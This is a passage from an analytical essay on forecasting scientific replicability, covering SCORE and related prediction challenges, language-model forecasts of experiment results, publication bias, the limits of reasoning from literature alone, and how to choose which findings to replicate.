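The organisers want models to score consistently below 0.20 before they consider automated prediction viable for assessing research. If half of all claims replicate, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could reach 0.20 by sorting them into two equal groups that replicate about 72% and 28% of the time. In Round 2, replication rates for the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths differed by about that much, but the target would require a similar gap across all claims, including those in the middle, which are the hardest to sort. The Center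 promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's own automated predictions.

### Which clues carry the information

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, forecast whether findings in experimental economics, psychology and social science would replicate, using only the original p-values and an estimate of the distribution of true effects in each field. Their forecasts had a lower average squared error than prediction markets on the same studies.

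A finding's p-value helps predict whether it will replicate because it shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. If a study finds an effect with p = 0.05 and its estimate is exactly right, a replication of the same size has a 50% chance of being significant. But estimates that only just reach significance are usually too large, so the real chance is lower. Vu and Faridani estimate it at 10% to 25%, depending on the field. In experimental economics, the chance is 25% at p = 0.05 and 40% at p = 0.01. It reaches 80% only when p is below 0.00006, which was true of about one in six findings in their sample.

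Publication bias does not change these figures in Vu and Faridani's model. If journals choose papers by p-value alone, they change how many findings with p = 0.04 are published, but the published ones are no less reliable than the unpublished ones. The model does not account for researchers who try several analyses and report the smallest p-value. If this is common enough, findings with p = 0.01 would be less reliable than Vu and Faridani estimate.

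Vu and Faridani found that differences in typical sample size explain most of the differences between fields in how likely findings are to replicate. At p = 0.05, a replication with the same sample size has a 34% chance of succeeding for randomised trials in economics and a 43% to 50% chance for observational studies in economics, which tend to be larger. These figures account only for chance error. A replication of a large observational study can repeat the same biased comparison in new data and get the same wrong answer.

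Plausibility also helps, and judging it doesn't seem to require much expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from a description alone, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), which covered 100 claims, found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants who used a structured procedure.

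More information does not guarantee a better forecast. The teams in Round 1 of the Challenge had the text and, for many claims, p-values, but still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Vu and Faridani tested their method on three sets of mostly experimental studies, so it may work less well on SCORE's wider mix.

### Predicting results directly

A language model can also try to predict an experiment's result without seeing any reported result. If it succeeds, researchers can use its prediction to check a published finding without relying on the paper's own statistics.

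Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. These experiments typically show people different messages and compare their answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to respond to each message as many different Americans would, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

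Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the truth. A campaigner could use those predictions to choose the best message, but not to decide whether the campaign is worth its cost. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

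The model also did less well on a second set of 15 very large studies, although human experts found those harder too. More complicated effects also seem harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the influence of another. Some of the interactions it failed to reproduce may not have been real effects.

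The BrainBench test measures how well language models can tell the original summary of a published neuroscience study from a version with altered results. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that the models were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. A model given extra training in neuroscience reached 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

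### Knowledge of the world or of the literature?

A model could do well on such tests by remembering the papers. The BrainBench researchers checked for this by comparing how predictable each summary was to the model with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Memorised text is much more predictable than its compressibility would suggest, and they found no sign of such a gap. Ashokkumar and colleagues looked at just the experiments that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation remained high.

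BrainBench counts the published result as the correct answer, a deeper problem that neither check addresses. In 2008 a model trained on psychiatric genetics could have predicted that the next new study of 5-HTTLPR would report an interaction with stress, because nearly all of them did, and it would have scored well while being wrong about depression. The survey experiments are better evidence that a model knows about people, because the researchers had registered them in advance and recruited large national samples, which left less room for chance and selective reporting.

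The most recent test used studies whose results came out after the models were trained. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict each effect. She excluded papers if she found results disclosed before the test period, and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled none for the papers she kept, but some for papers she had excluded.

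OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. With effects measured in standard deviations, its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The model's typical error (the square root of 0.021) was about 0.15, and the typical effect (the square root of 0.040) was about 0.20. Some of that error is random noise in the trials. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the typical error was about 0.12.

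When GPT-6 Astra's forecast for one effect was 0.10 higher than for another, the actual effect was on average 0.086 higher, so its forecasts did not double effects as GPT-4's did. Five of the six models Vivalt tested were also well calibrated. The ranges they gave as 80% likely to contain the result contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so the width of a range partly indicated how hard the result was to predict.

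Memory probably does not explain these results, because the models still beat the average-effect rule when Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with those they had predicted best. The selection of questions is a greater concern, because she could match only 1,459 of her original 14,103 questions closely enough to a usable published result. She also notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

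A model may predict well when a new trial resembles many earlier ones and fail when it does not. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested models that predict behaviour from descriptions of experiments. Under new conditions, the models sometimes made wildly inaccurate predictions and even got the direction of real relationships wrong, and the usual tests did not reveal the problem. A model's accuracy on familiar kinds of experiment is therefore limited evidence that it can tell whether a surprising finding is true.

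### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a forecaster who knew the true size of every effect would make mistakes, because chance affects replications as well as original studies. Suppose a third of claims have no effect, a third have a true correlation of 0.10 and a third have a true correlation of 0.25. Each replication has 545 people, the median in SCORE. About 2.5% of replications in the first group, 65% in the second and nearly 100% in the third would be significant in the original direction. This forecaster would predict 87% of the outcomes correctly and have a Brier score of 0.08.

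That is far better than the organisers' target of 0.20, so chance in the replications is not the main limit on forecasters. But hidden differences between the original study and the replication reduce the accuracy forecasters can reach in practice. Devezer and Buzbas (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not replicable" is not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, point out that exact replications are rarely possible, so a second team might reach the opposite verdict on the same claim.

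The outcome also depends on the criterion for a successful replication. In SCORE, the share of successes ranged from 29% to 75% across criteria. A forecaster who correctly predicts a small real effect may be marked right under one criterion and wrong under another. When van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás combined each SCORE original with its replication, using methods that correct for bias, they found a significant effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs. Some claims that counted as failures may therefore be true.

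A failed replication can be weak evidence against a finding if it is no larger than the original study. Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding in experimental economics with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of having a true effect close to zero. One successful replication of the same size lowers this to 2%, but one failed replication raises it only to 21%, because a replication of that size would probably fail even if there were a modest real effect. Forecasters who train on such failures are therefore learning partly from noise.

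### Whether authors could imitate the clues

The papers in SCORE appeared between 2009 and 2018, before anyone used automated scores to judge them. If journals or funders began to rely on such scores, authors would have a reason to raise their own. An author could run a draft through a journal's model and revise the wording until the score improved, without changing the experiment.

Some clues that a finding will replicate are harder to produce without fabricating data than others. Researchers can easily change a paper's wording, and may need only a few more analyses to get a smaller p-value. Collecting a sample ten times as large costs a great deal of money, so sample size should remain a useful sign among honest papers, but a forger can invent any number of participants. Paper mills could learn to fabricate large samples and tiny p-values for dull, plausible hypotheses, and a model trained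 on older papers might rate their papers above genuine work.

If plausibility is rewarded, researchers could improve their scores without cheating, by testing things that most people already believe. More of their findings would replicate, but readers would learn less from each one, and a true but surprising discovery would get a low score. Anyone who used these predictions to choose what to trust would have to keep replicating a random sample of papers, including some with high scores, to find out whether the clues still predicted replication.

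## How far a reader limited to the literature is misled, and what better analysis could recover

Human forecasters who worked from papers alone correctly predicted about three in four of SCORE's replication results. Readers can do much better or much worse than that, depending on the kind of error. The table compares the cases described so far.

| Case | Kind of error | Visible in print? | What exposed it | What reading alone could do |
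|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical biology | Chance, selection, unreported methods | Mostly not | Repeated experiments | Expect smaller effects, without knowing which would vanish |
| Social science | Chance, selection, flexible analysis | Partly | New data, reanalysis | Sort claims, with about three in four right |
| Depression genes | Low power, selection | Yes, across many papers | Data on hundreds of thousands of people | Distrust the whole literature |
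| Cell lines, antibodies | Wrong materials | Rarely, until someone tests them | DNA profiles, knockout cells | Look up known problems |
| Paper mills | Fabrication | Often | Text screening, shared images, editors' records | Flag suspect papers |
| Clinical trials | False patient data | Rarely | Patient spreadsheets | Find roughly one in six |
| Chemical reactions | Unpublished failures | Only as a gap | Robot experiments | Suspect that better conditions exist |
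| Crystal structures | Faulty database entries | Usually | Charge calculations | Find most faults and repair many |
| Mathematics | Faulty proofs | Yes | Formal proof | Find the error and prove the theorem another way |

Reading worked best where something outside the paper limits the possible answers. The charges in a crystal have to balance, and a proof has to follow from its assumptions, so readers could find errors in crystal structures and proofs, and often correct them. In biology and psychology, readers could sometimes tell that a literature was unreliable, as with research on candidate genes for depression, but knowing this did not give them the right answer.

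An error that takes a laboratory to find can be easy to look up afterwards. Researchers needed DNA from frozen samples to establish that the cell line MDA-MB-435 came from a melanoma, but anyone can now find this in a register and apply it to more than a thousand papers. Readers often don't check for such corrections. According to *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, only 3% of the articles that cite a paper after it has failed to replicate also cite the replication. A machine that connected every claim with later tests of it could avoid many mistakes that human readers make, even if it were no better than they are at judging papers.

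AI systems can also repeat errors that would have been easy to check. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes "Bixonimania", an apparently fabricated disease that appeared in preprints under the name of a researcher who did not exist. AI systems repeated the claim, and so did human researchers who relied on their output.

### A conclusion that needs four findings

Suppose someone concludes from the literature that a drug will shrink a tumour. The conclusion depends on four findings all being sound: that a certain gene is active in the tumour, that the gene makes the tumour grow, that the drug blocks the gene, and that the drug reaches the tumour. If the findings are independent, the chance that all four are sound is the product of their separate chances.

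| How the reader picks findings | Chance that each is sound | Chance that all four are |
|---|---|---|
| Any published finding | 50% | 6% |
| Top-rated fifth, Round 3 of the Challenge | 61% | 14% |
| Top-rated fifth, Round 2 of the Challenge | 78% | 37% |

The 50% is a round figure based on SCORE. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 55% of individual claims in that project replicated, slightly more than the share of papers that did. The other two figures are the replication rates that the Center for Open Science found among the claims that automated forecasts rated highest. All three figures come from research on people, so a chain of cancer findings might be more or less reliable. A replication rate is also only a proxy for soundness, and a conclusion can be true even if the evidence for it is false.

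A reader who thought "p < 0.05" meant a finding had a 95% chance of being true would give the conclusion an 81% chance, when the right figure is 6%. Errors that seem tolerable in single papers therefore become serious when someone combines papers.

Using only top-rated findings helps, but it discards most of the literature. In Round 2, keeping only the top fifth would have lost 72% of the claims that replicated. A reader whose conclusion depends on four particular findings also needs all four to be in the top fifth. If their ratings are unrelated, that happens for only one conclusion in 625.

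Redundant evidence is a better remedy where it exists. Suppose each finding has a 50% chance of being sound. If two independent findings support each of the four steps, and either is enough, each step has a 75% chance of holding and the conclusion has a 32% chance. With three findings per step, the conclusion's chance rises to 59%. But the two findings may depend on the same mislabelled cells or the same dataset. Suppose a shared flaw ruins both a quarter of the time, and separate errors ruin a third of the remaining findings. Each finding still has a 50% chance of being sound, but the conclusion's chance drops from 32% to 20%.

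Errors shared between different steps can raise the chance that every step is sound. If all four findings come from one laboratory and are either all sound or all unsound depending on the quality of its work, the chance that all are sound could be as high as 50%. A reader therefore benefits from having different sources for the same step, but gains nothing from spreading the steps across many laboratories of equal quality.

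### What a reader gains by knowing about the bias

In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016), Nissen, Magidson and colleagues modelled readers who judge a claim only from published papers. In one example, the claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. A study gives a positive result 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and negative results are a tenth as likely as positive ones to be published.

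If the claim is false, 71% of the published papers will still be positive:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

If it is true, 94% will be. A reader who knows about the bias can compare the papers with these two figures, while one who does not will expect 20% and 60%. The two readers reach very different conclusions from the same ten papers:

| Published papers | Chance the claim is true, ignoring the bias | Chance the claim is true, allowing for it |
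|---|---|---|
| 7 positive, 3 negative | 97% | 0.8% |
| 9 positive, 1 negative | 99.9% | 22% |
| 10 positive | 99.98% | 63% |

The seven-to-three split is about what a false claim would produce, so the informed reader can reject the claim almost completely without any new experiment. This is probably the largest improvement better analysis can offer, and it requires no special intelligence.

Correcting for publication bias requires knowing how strong the bias is. Nissen and colleagues' best evidence comes from 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they published three as negative and five with their results presented as positive. Outsiders could work this out because the regulator had a list of all the trials. Most fields have no such list, and Nissen and colleagues think researchers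 usually cannot estimate the bias accurately.

Andrews and Kasy (2017) are more hopeful in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*. They estimate how the chance of publication depends on a study's result, either by comparing original studies with systematic replications or by examining the pattern of results across many studies of one question. A reader without a laboratory could use the second method, though it requires stronger assumptions about the missing results.

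A wrong estimate of the bias can badly mislead a reader. If negative results were a hundredth as likely as positive ones to appear, instead of a tenth, then two in three sets of ten papers on a false claim would be entirely positive. The reader in the table would give each of those claims a 63% chance of being true. Some literatures are this one-sided. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* cites a survey of 1,915 articles on markers that might predict how a cancer will develop. More than 90% reported a positive result, and fewer than 1.5% reported only negative ones.

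*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI research systems will make the problem worse. A search tends to return papers that agree with the hypothesis, the model turns them into a tidier story than the evidence supports, and an automated reviewer rewards confidence. Chauhan estimates that the three stages together more than double the distortion (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18), but chose those multipliers from loosely related studies and did not measure them in any working system.

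The concern about searching is still well founded. If a search missed the three negative papers in the first row of the table, even the informed reader would give the claim a 43% chance of being true instead of 0.8%. A system that overlooks the few published negative papers loses most of the information the literature contains about a claim.

### The argument for a limit

Some errors may be beyond the reach of any analysis, however good. The argument runs as follows:

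1. A reader without a laboratory can use only what already exists: papers, shared data and general knowledge.
2. Evidence supports a claim only if it would be more likely to exist were the claim true than were it false.
3. For some claims, everything the reader has would look the same either way.
4. No analysis can tell the reader whether those claims are true.

The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this limit. A calculation on a set of data can bring out information about the world that was hard to notice, but it cannot add any. People who disagree about the limit mostly disagree about how often the evidence would look the same.

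Suppose researchers have published 20 papers on a question, all positive. A reader cannot tell from the count whether the effect is real, but the p-values may differ depending on whether it is. The table shows how many of them should fall below 0.01 under various conditions.

| How the 20 positive papers arose | p-values below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Real effect, 80% power | 15 |
| Real effect, 20% power | 7 |
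| No effect, journals publish only significant results | 4 |
| No effect, researchers report the smallest p-value from about 130 independent analyses | 15 |
| No effect, slight confounding in studies of 10,000 people | 15 |
| No effect, invented data | As many as the forger likes |

If selection is the only problem and the studies would have 80% power to detect a real effect, the p-values are enough to tell whether the effect is real. Finding 15 of 20 below 0.01 is about a million times more likely with a real effect than without one. With 20% power, as in much of the candidate-gene research, a real effect would be expected to put only seven of the 20 below 0.01. That result is only about three times more likely with a real effect than without one.

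Analytic flexibility can imitate a real effect, but in experiments this takes a lot of work. In *Ambitious P-Hacking and P-Curve 4.0*, a post on the Data Colada blog, Uri, Joe and Leif (2016) report simulations in which a researcher who had already pushed the p-value for a nonexistent effect below 0.05 needed nine times as many analyses to get it below 0.01. The researcher had only 96 analyses to choose from, so the attempt often failed. They also changed p-curve, a test based on the distribution of p-values, to put more weight on p-values below 0.025, which makes it less likely to mistake analytic flexibility for a real effect.

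However, the absence of p-values bunched just below 0.05 doesn't prove that the analysis was honest. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers* (2021) notes that researchers have rarely found such bunching, and suggests that some common ways of searching for a significant result may not produce it.

In observational research, where nobody assigns people to groups at random, a false result can easily have a tiny p-value. Students who attend more classes may get better grades only because they also study harder at home. If the analysis leaves out home study, attendance will seem to improve grades, and a larger sample will make the p-value smaller. Among 10,000 people, a misleading correlation of 0.028 produces the same spread of p-values as a real effect tested with 80% power.

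Bruns and Ioannidis (2016), in *p-Curve and p-Hacking in Observational Research*, altered data on economic growth in 99 countries so that malaria had no effect on growth. They then ran 5,005 analyses with different control variables on each of 100 random samples of the countries. In 23.4% of the results, malaria appeared to have a statistically significant negative effect on growth. When they simulated researchers who searched for such results and published them, the p-values had the pattern expected of a real effect.

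Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2019), in *P-curve won't do your laundry*, reply that this confuses a chance result with a real association that has another cause. In a large American survey, shotgun owners reported more female sexual partners than other people did. The association is strong and recurs in other years, but it almost disappears after controlling for gender, because men are more likely to own shotguns and to have female sexual partners. P-curve correctly indicates that the association will replicate, and Simonsohn and colleagues argue that no statistical test could be expected to identify its cause.

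They are right about what p-curve measures, but someone choosing a drug or a policy needs to know the cause. More data of the same kind would not help, since a new survey would find the same association. The limit in the argument above therefore also applies to an experimenter who repeats an observational study, unless they change the design, such as by assigning people to groups at random.

### What else a reader can use

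The two worlds have identical papers on one question, but they are much less likely to match in everything else a reader could consult. If selection alone had produced the 20 positive papers, researchers would have needed to run about 400 studies, compared with 25 if the effect were real and the studies had 80% power. A reader who knows that only 30 laboratories work on the subject, and that each study takes a year, can nearly rule out 400 studies.

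A real effect also has consequences in other fields. For instance, the gene activity of the cell line MDA-MB-435 did not fit a breast cancer, so a reader could have become suspicious of the line even if no paper using it contained a visible mistake.

Raw data can distinguish between explanations that a summary cannot. The shotgun survey recorded gender, so anyone with the data can check whether gender explains the association. But authors often don't share their data. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* cites an examination of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not.

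Weak clues add up quickly if they are independent. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a reader finds five clues that are each twice as likely to appear if it is true. Together they raise the chance to 97%. A forecaster who is right three times in four does only as well as someone with fewer than two such clues. Either most papers contain few independent clues, or people miss many of them. A better reader would do much better only if people are missing them.

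Better analysis has sometimes reached the answer that new data later supported. For ego depletion, the supposed loss of willpower with use, Replication Index reports that a simple meta-analysis estimated the effect at 0.6 standard deviations. A meta-analysis corrected for publication bias put it below 0.1, and so did credible replications. But different corrections often give different estimates from the same studies, and before the replications came out, a reader would have struggled to know which one to believe.

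Even when a reader cannot find out whether a claim is true, an accurate estimate of the chance is useful. Suppose acting on the four-finding conclusion costs $10 million and returns $50 million if all four findings are sound, and nothing otherwise. If the chance that all four are sound is 81%, the average return is about $41 million, and acting looks like an excellent investment. If the chance is 6%, the average return is about $3 million, so the reader would do better to test the conclusion first or not act on it.

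### What people expect of AI without experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. The experiments that would produce them take months or years because they must wait for cells to grow.

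*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that more intelligent minds need less data. People had lenses for more than 2,000 years before anyone built a microscope good enough to discover cells, so the materials for a discovery can go unused for a very long time. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels. This supports the argument less well than the lens example, because they relied on already knowing his face. They would have learned almost nothing about a stranger from the same 42 pixels.

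Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a more extreme claim in a short story, "That Alien Message". A superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, he wrote, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that such a video contains almost no evidence about gravity between masses. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment and enclose it to keep out the wind.

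More video would not help much either, because the two-thousandth frame repeats what the first twenty contained. titotal concludes that "you need observations, and those observations need to be fit for purpose". The pictures of an apple and some grass in the essay are computer-generated, so a mind that deduced the laws of physics from them would have been studying an animator's choices, much as a reader of fabricated papers is studying the fabricator's choices.

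Part of this dispute is about what counts as success. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, not that it would know the theory was true. Thinking of a hypothesis takes far less evidence than confirming it. Similarly, a reader may find an excellent hypothesis in the scientific literature but have no way to be sure of it.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these. He expects AI to speed up biology enormously, but he lists "need for data" and the speed of the outside world among the factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. He gives the example of particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose among them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

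Biologists sometimes object that AI cannot improve bad data ("garbage in, garbage out"). Amodei answers that AI should be thought of as a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments, through robots or by instructing people. That may well be right, but he thereby concedes the objection for a reader without a laboratory. His best evidence for what such a reader could do is CRISPR. Biologists had known about this bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

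Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives more recent examples of good ideas that came from reading. José Penadés and his team in London had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the correct one ranked first. At Stanford, Gary Peltz chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did.

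The company has an interest in telling success stories about its own product, and two cases don't establish how often the agent is right. Even taken at face value, both cases relied on experiments to sort the good suggestions from the bad. Penadés could recognise the right explanation among the five because his team had done the experiments, and tests on the liver cells showed which of Co-Scientist's three drugs was useless. Google DeepMind itself concludes that AI has made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive in most fields. Mathematics and computer science are exceptions because a computer can often check the ideas.

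AI agents may also fail to extract what the literature does contain. Princeton's *SciConBench* gives them questions from Cochrane's systematic reviews and lets them search the web, but blocks those reviews. It compares the facts in the agents' conclusions with those in the expert reviews, combining precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The best agent in the original study scored 0.337. The experts had also worked mainly from existing studies, so much of this gap probably comes from the agents' analysis and could shrink with better models, without new experiments.

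None of these writers thinks reading is enough for most of science. They disagree about how many experiments a more intelligent reader would still need. *Think Twice* suggests that such a reader might learn from ten experiments what would take others a thousand, which makes the choice of experiments very important.

### Choosing which findings to test

The Center for Open Science hopes automated scores will help people direct replication money to the claims that most need checking. The scores can be useful for this even when they are too inaccurate to replace replication.

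Suppose a conclusion rests on four findings, three with a 90% chance of being sound and one with a 30% chance, and a team will abandon the conclusion as soon as one of them fails. The team will need 1.8 replications on average if it tests the weakest finding first, compared with 3.4 if it tests it last. To choose the better order, the team only has to rank the findings by how likely they are to be sound, and the models in the Predicting Replicability Challenge were better at ranking claims than at estimating their exact chances.

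When the tests have different costs, the team should divide each cost by the chance that the finding will fail, and start with the test that has the lowest ratio. A $1,000 test of a finding with a 30% chance of failing should come before a $10,000 test of one with a 70% chance. If the team stops once a finding fails, this order costs $8,000 on average, compared with $10,300 for the reverse.

Testing in sequence saves money but takes longer. If each replication takes a year, the team in the first example will need 1.8 years on average, while running all four at once would take one year and cost more than twice as much. These calculations hold only if each replication gives a clear answer, which often requires a much larger sample than the original study had.

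The biggest savings come from testing something that many papers depend on. Past projects differ greatly in how much they settled for the effort:

| Project | What it took | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE | 865 researchers for the whole programme, 2019 to 2026 | Claims from 164 papers, by replication |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology | About seven years | 50 experiments from 23 papers |
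| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 56 laboratories, with a limit of about $1,300 per replication | 45 experiments with valid results |
| Test of candidate genes for depression | Existing data on up to 443,264 people | 18 genes, the subject of hundreds of papers |
| Test of MDA-MB-435 | DNA profiles, including some from samples frozen in the 1970s | The cells used in at least 1,205 papers |

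SCORE and the two biology projects sampled papers to learn about whole fields, so their organizers had no reason to pick the tests that would settle the most questions. Someone who wants to correct the literature should look for more cases like the last two. One would be testing antibodies against every human protein, which would cost $50 million or more.

New laboratories will make some tests cheaper. Google DeepMind mentions $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a network of automated facilities and an £81 million materials research centre in Britain. It adds that automation suits only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster.

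If the original experiment was a computation, an AI agent can repeat it without a laboratory. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained to do this. Its developers took 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science, removed figures that reported results, and gave the agent 310 tasks of reproducing those figures. Faraday did 6% better than Claude and 8% better than Codex, two general coding agents. If agents become reliable at this, readers in these fields could check most of the findings they use instead of only a few.

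In laboratory science, the most useful test may be a check on an assumption that many papers share, rather than a replication. A team that repeated the most doubtful experiment on MDA-MB-435 could easily have got the original result, because it would have used the same melanoma cells. Scoring each paper would not have led a reader to the DNA test either. The reader would have had to notice that more than a thousand papers shared one assumption and ask whether anyone had checked it.
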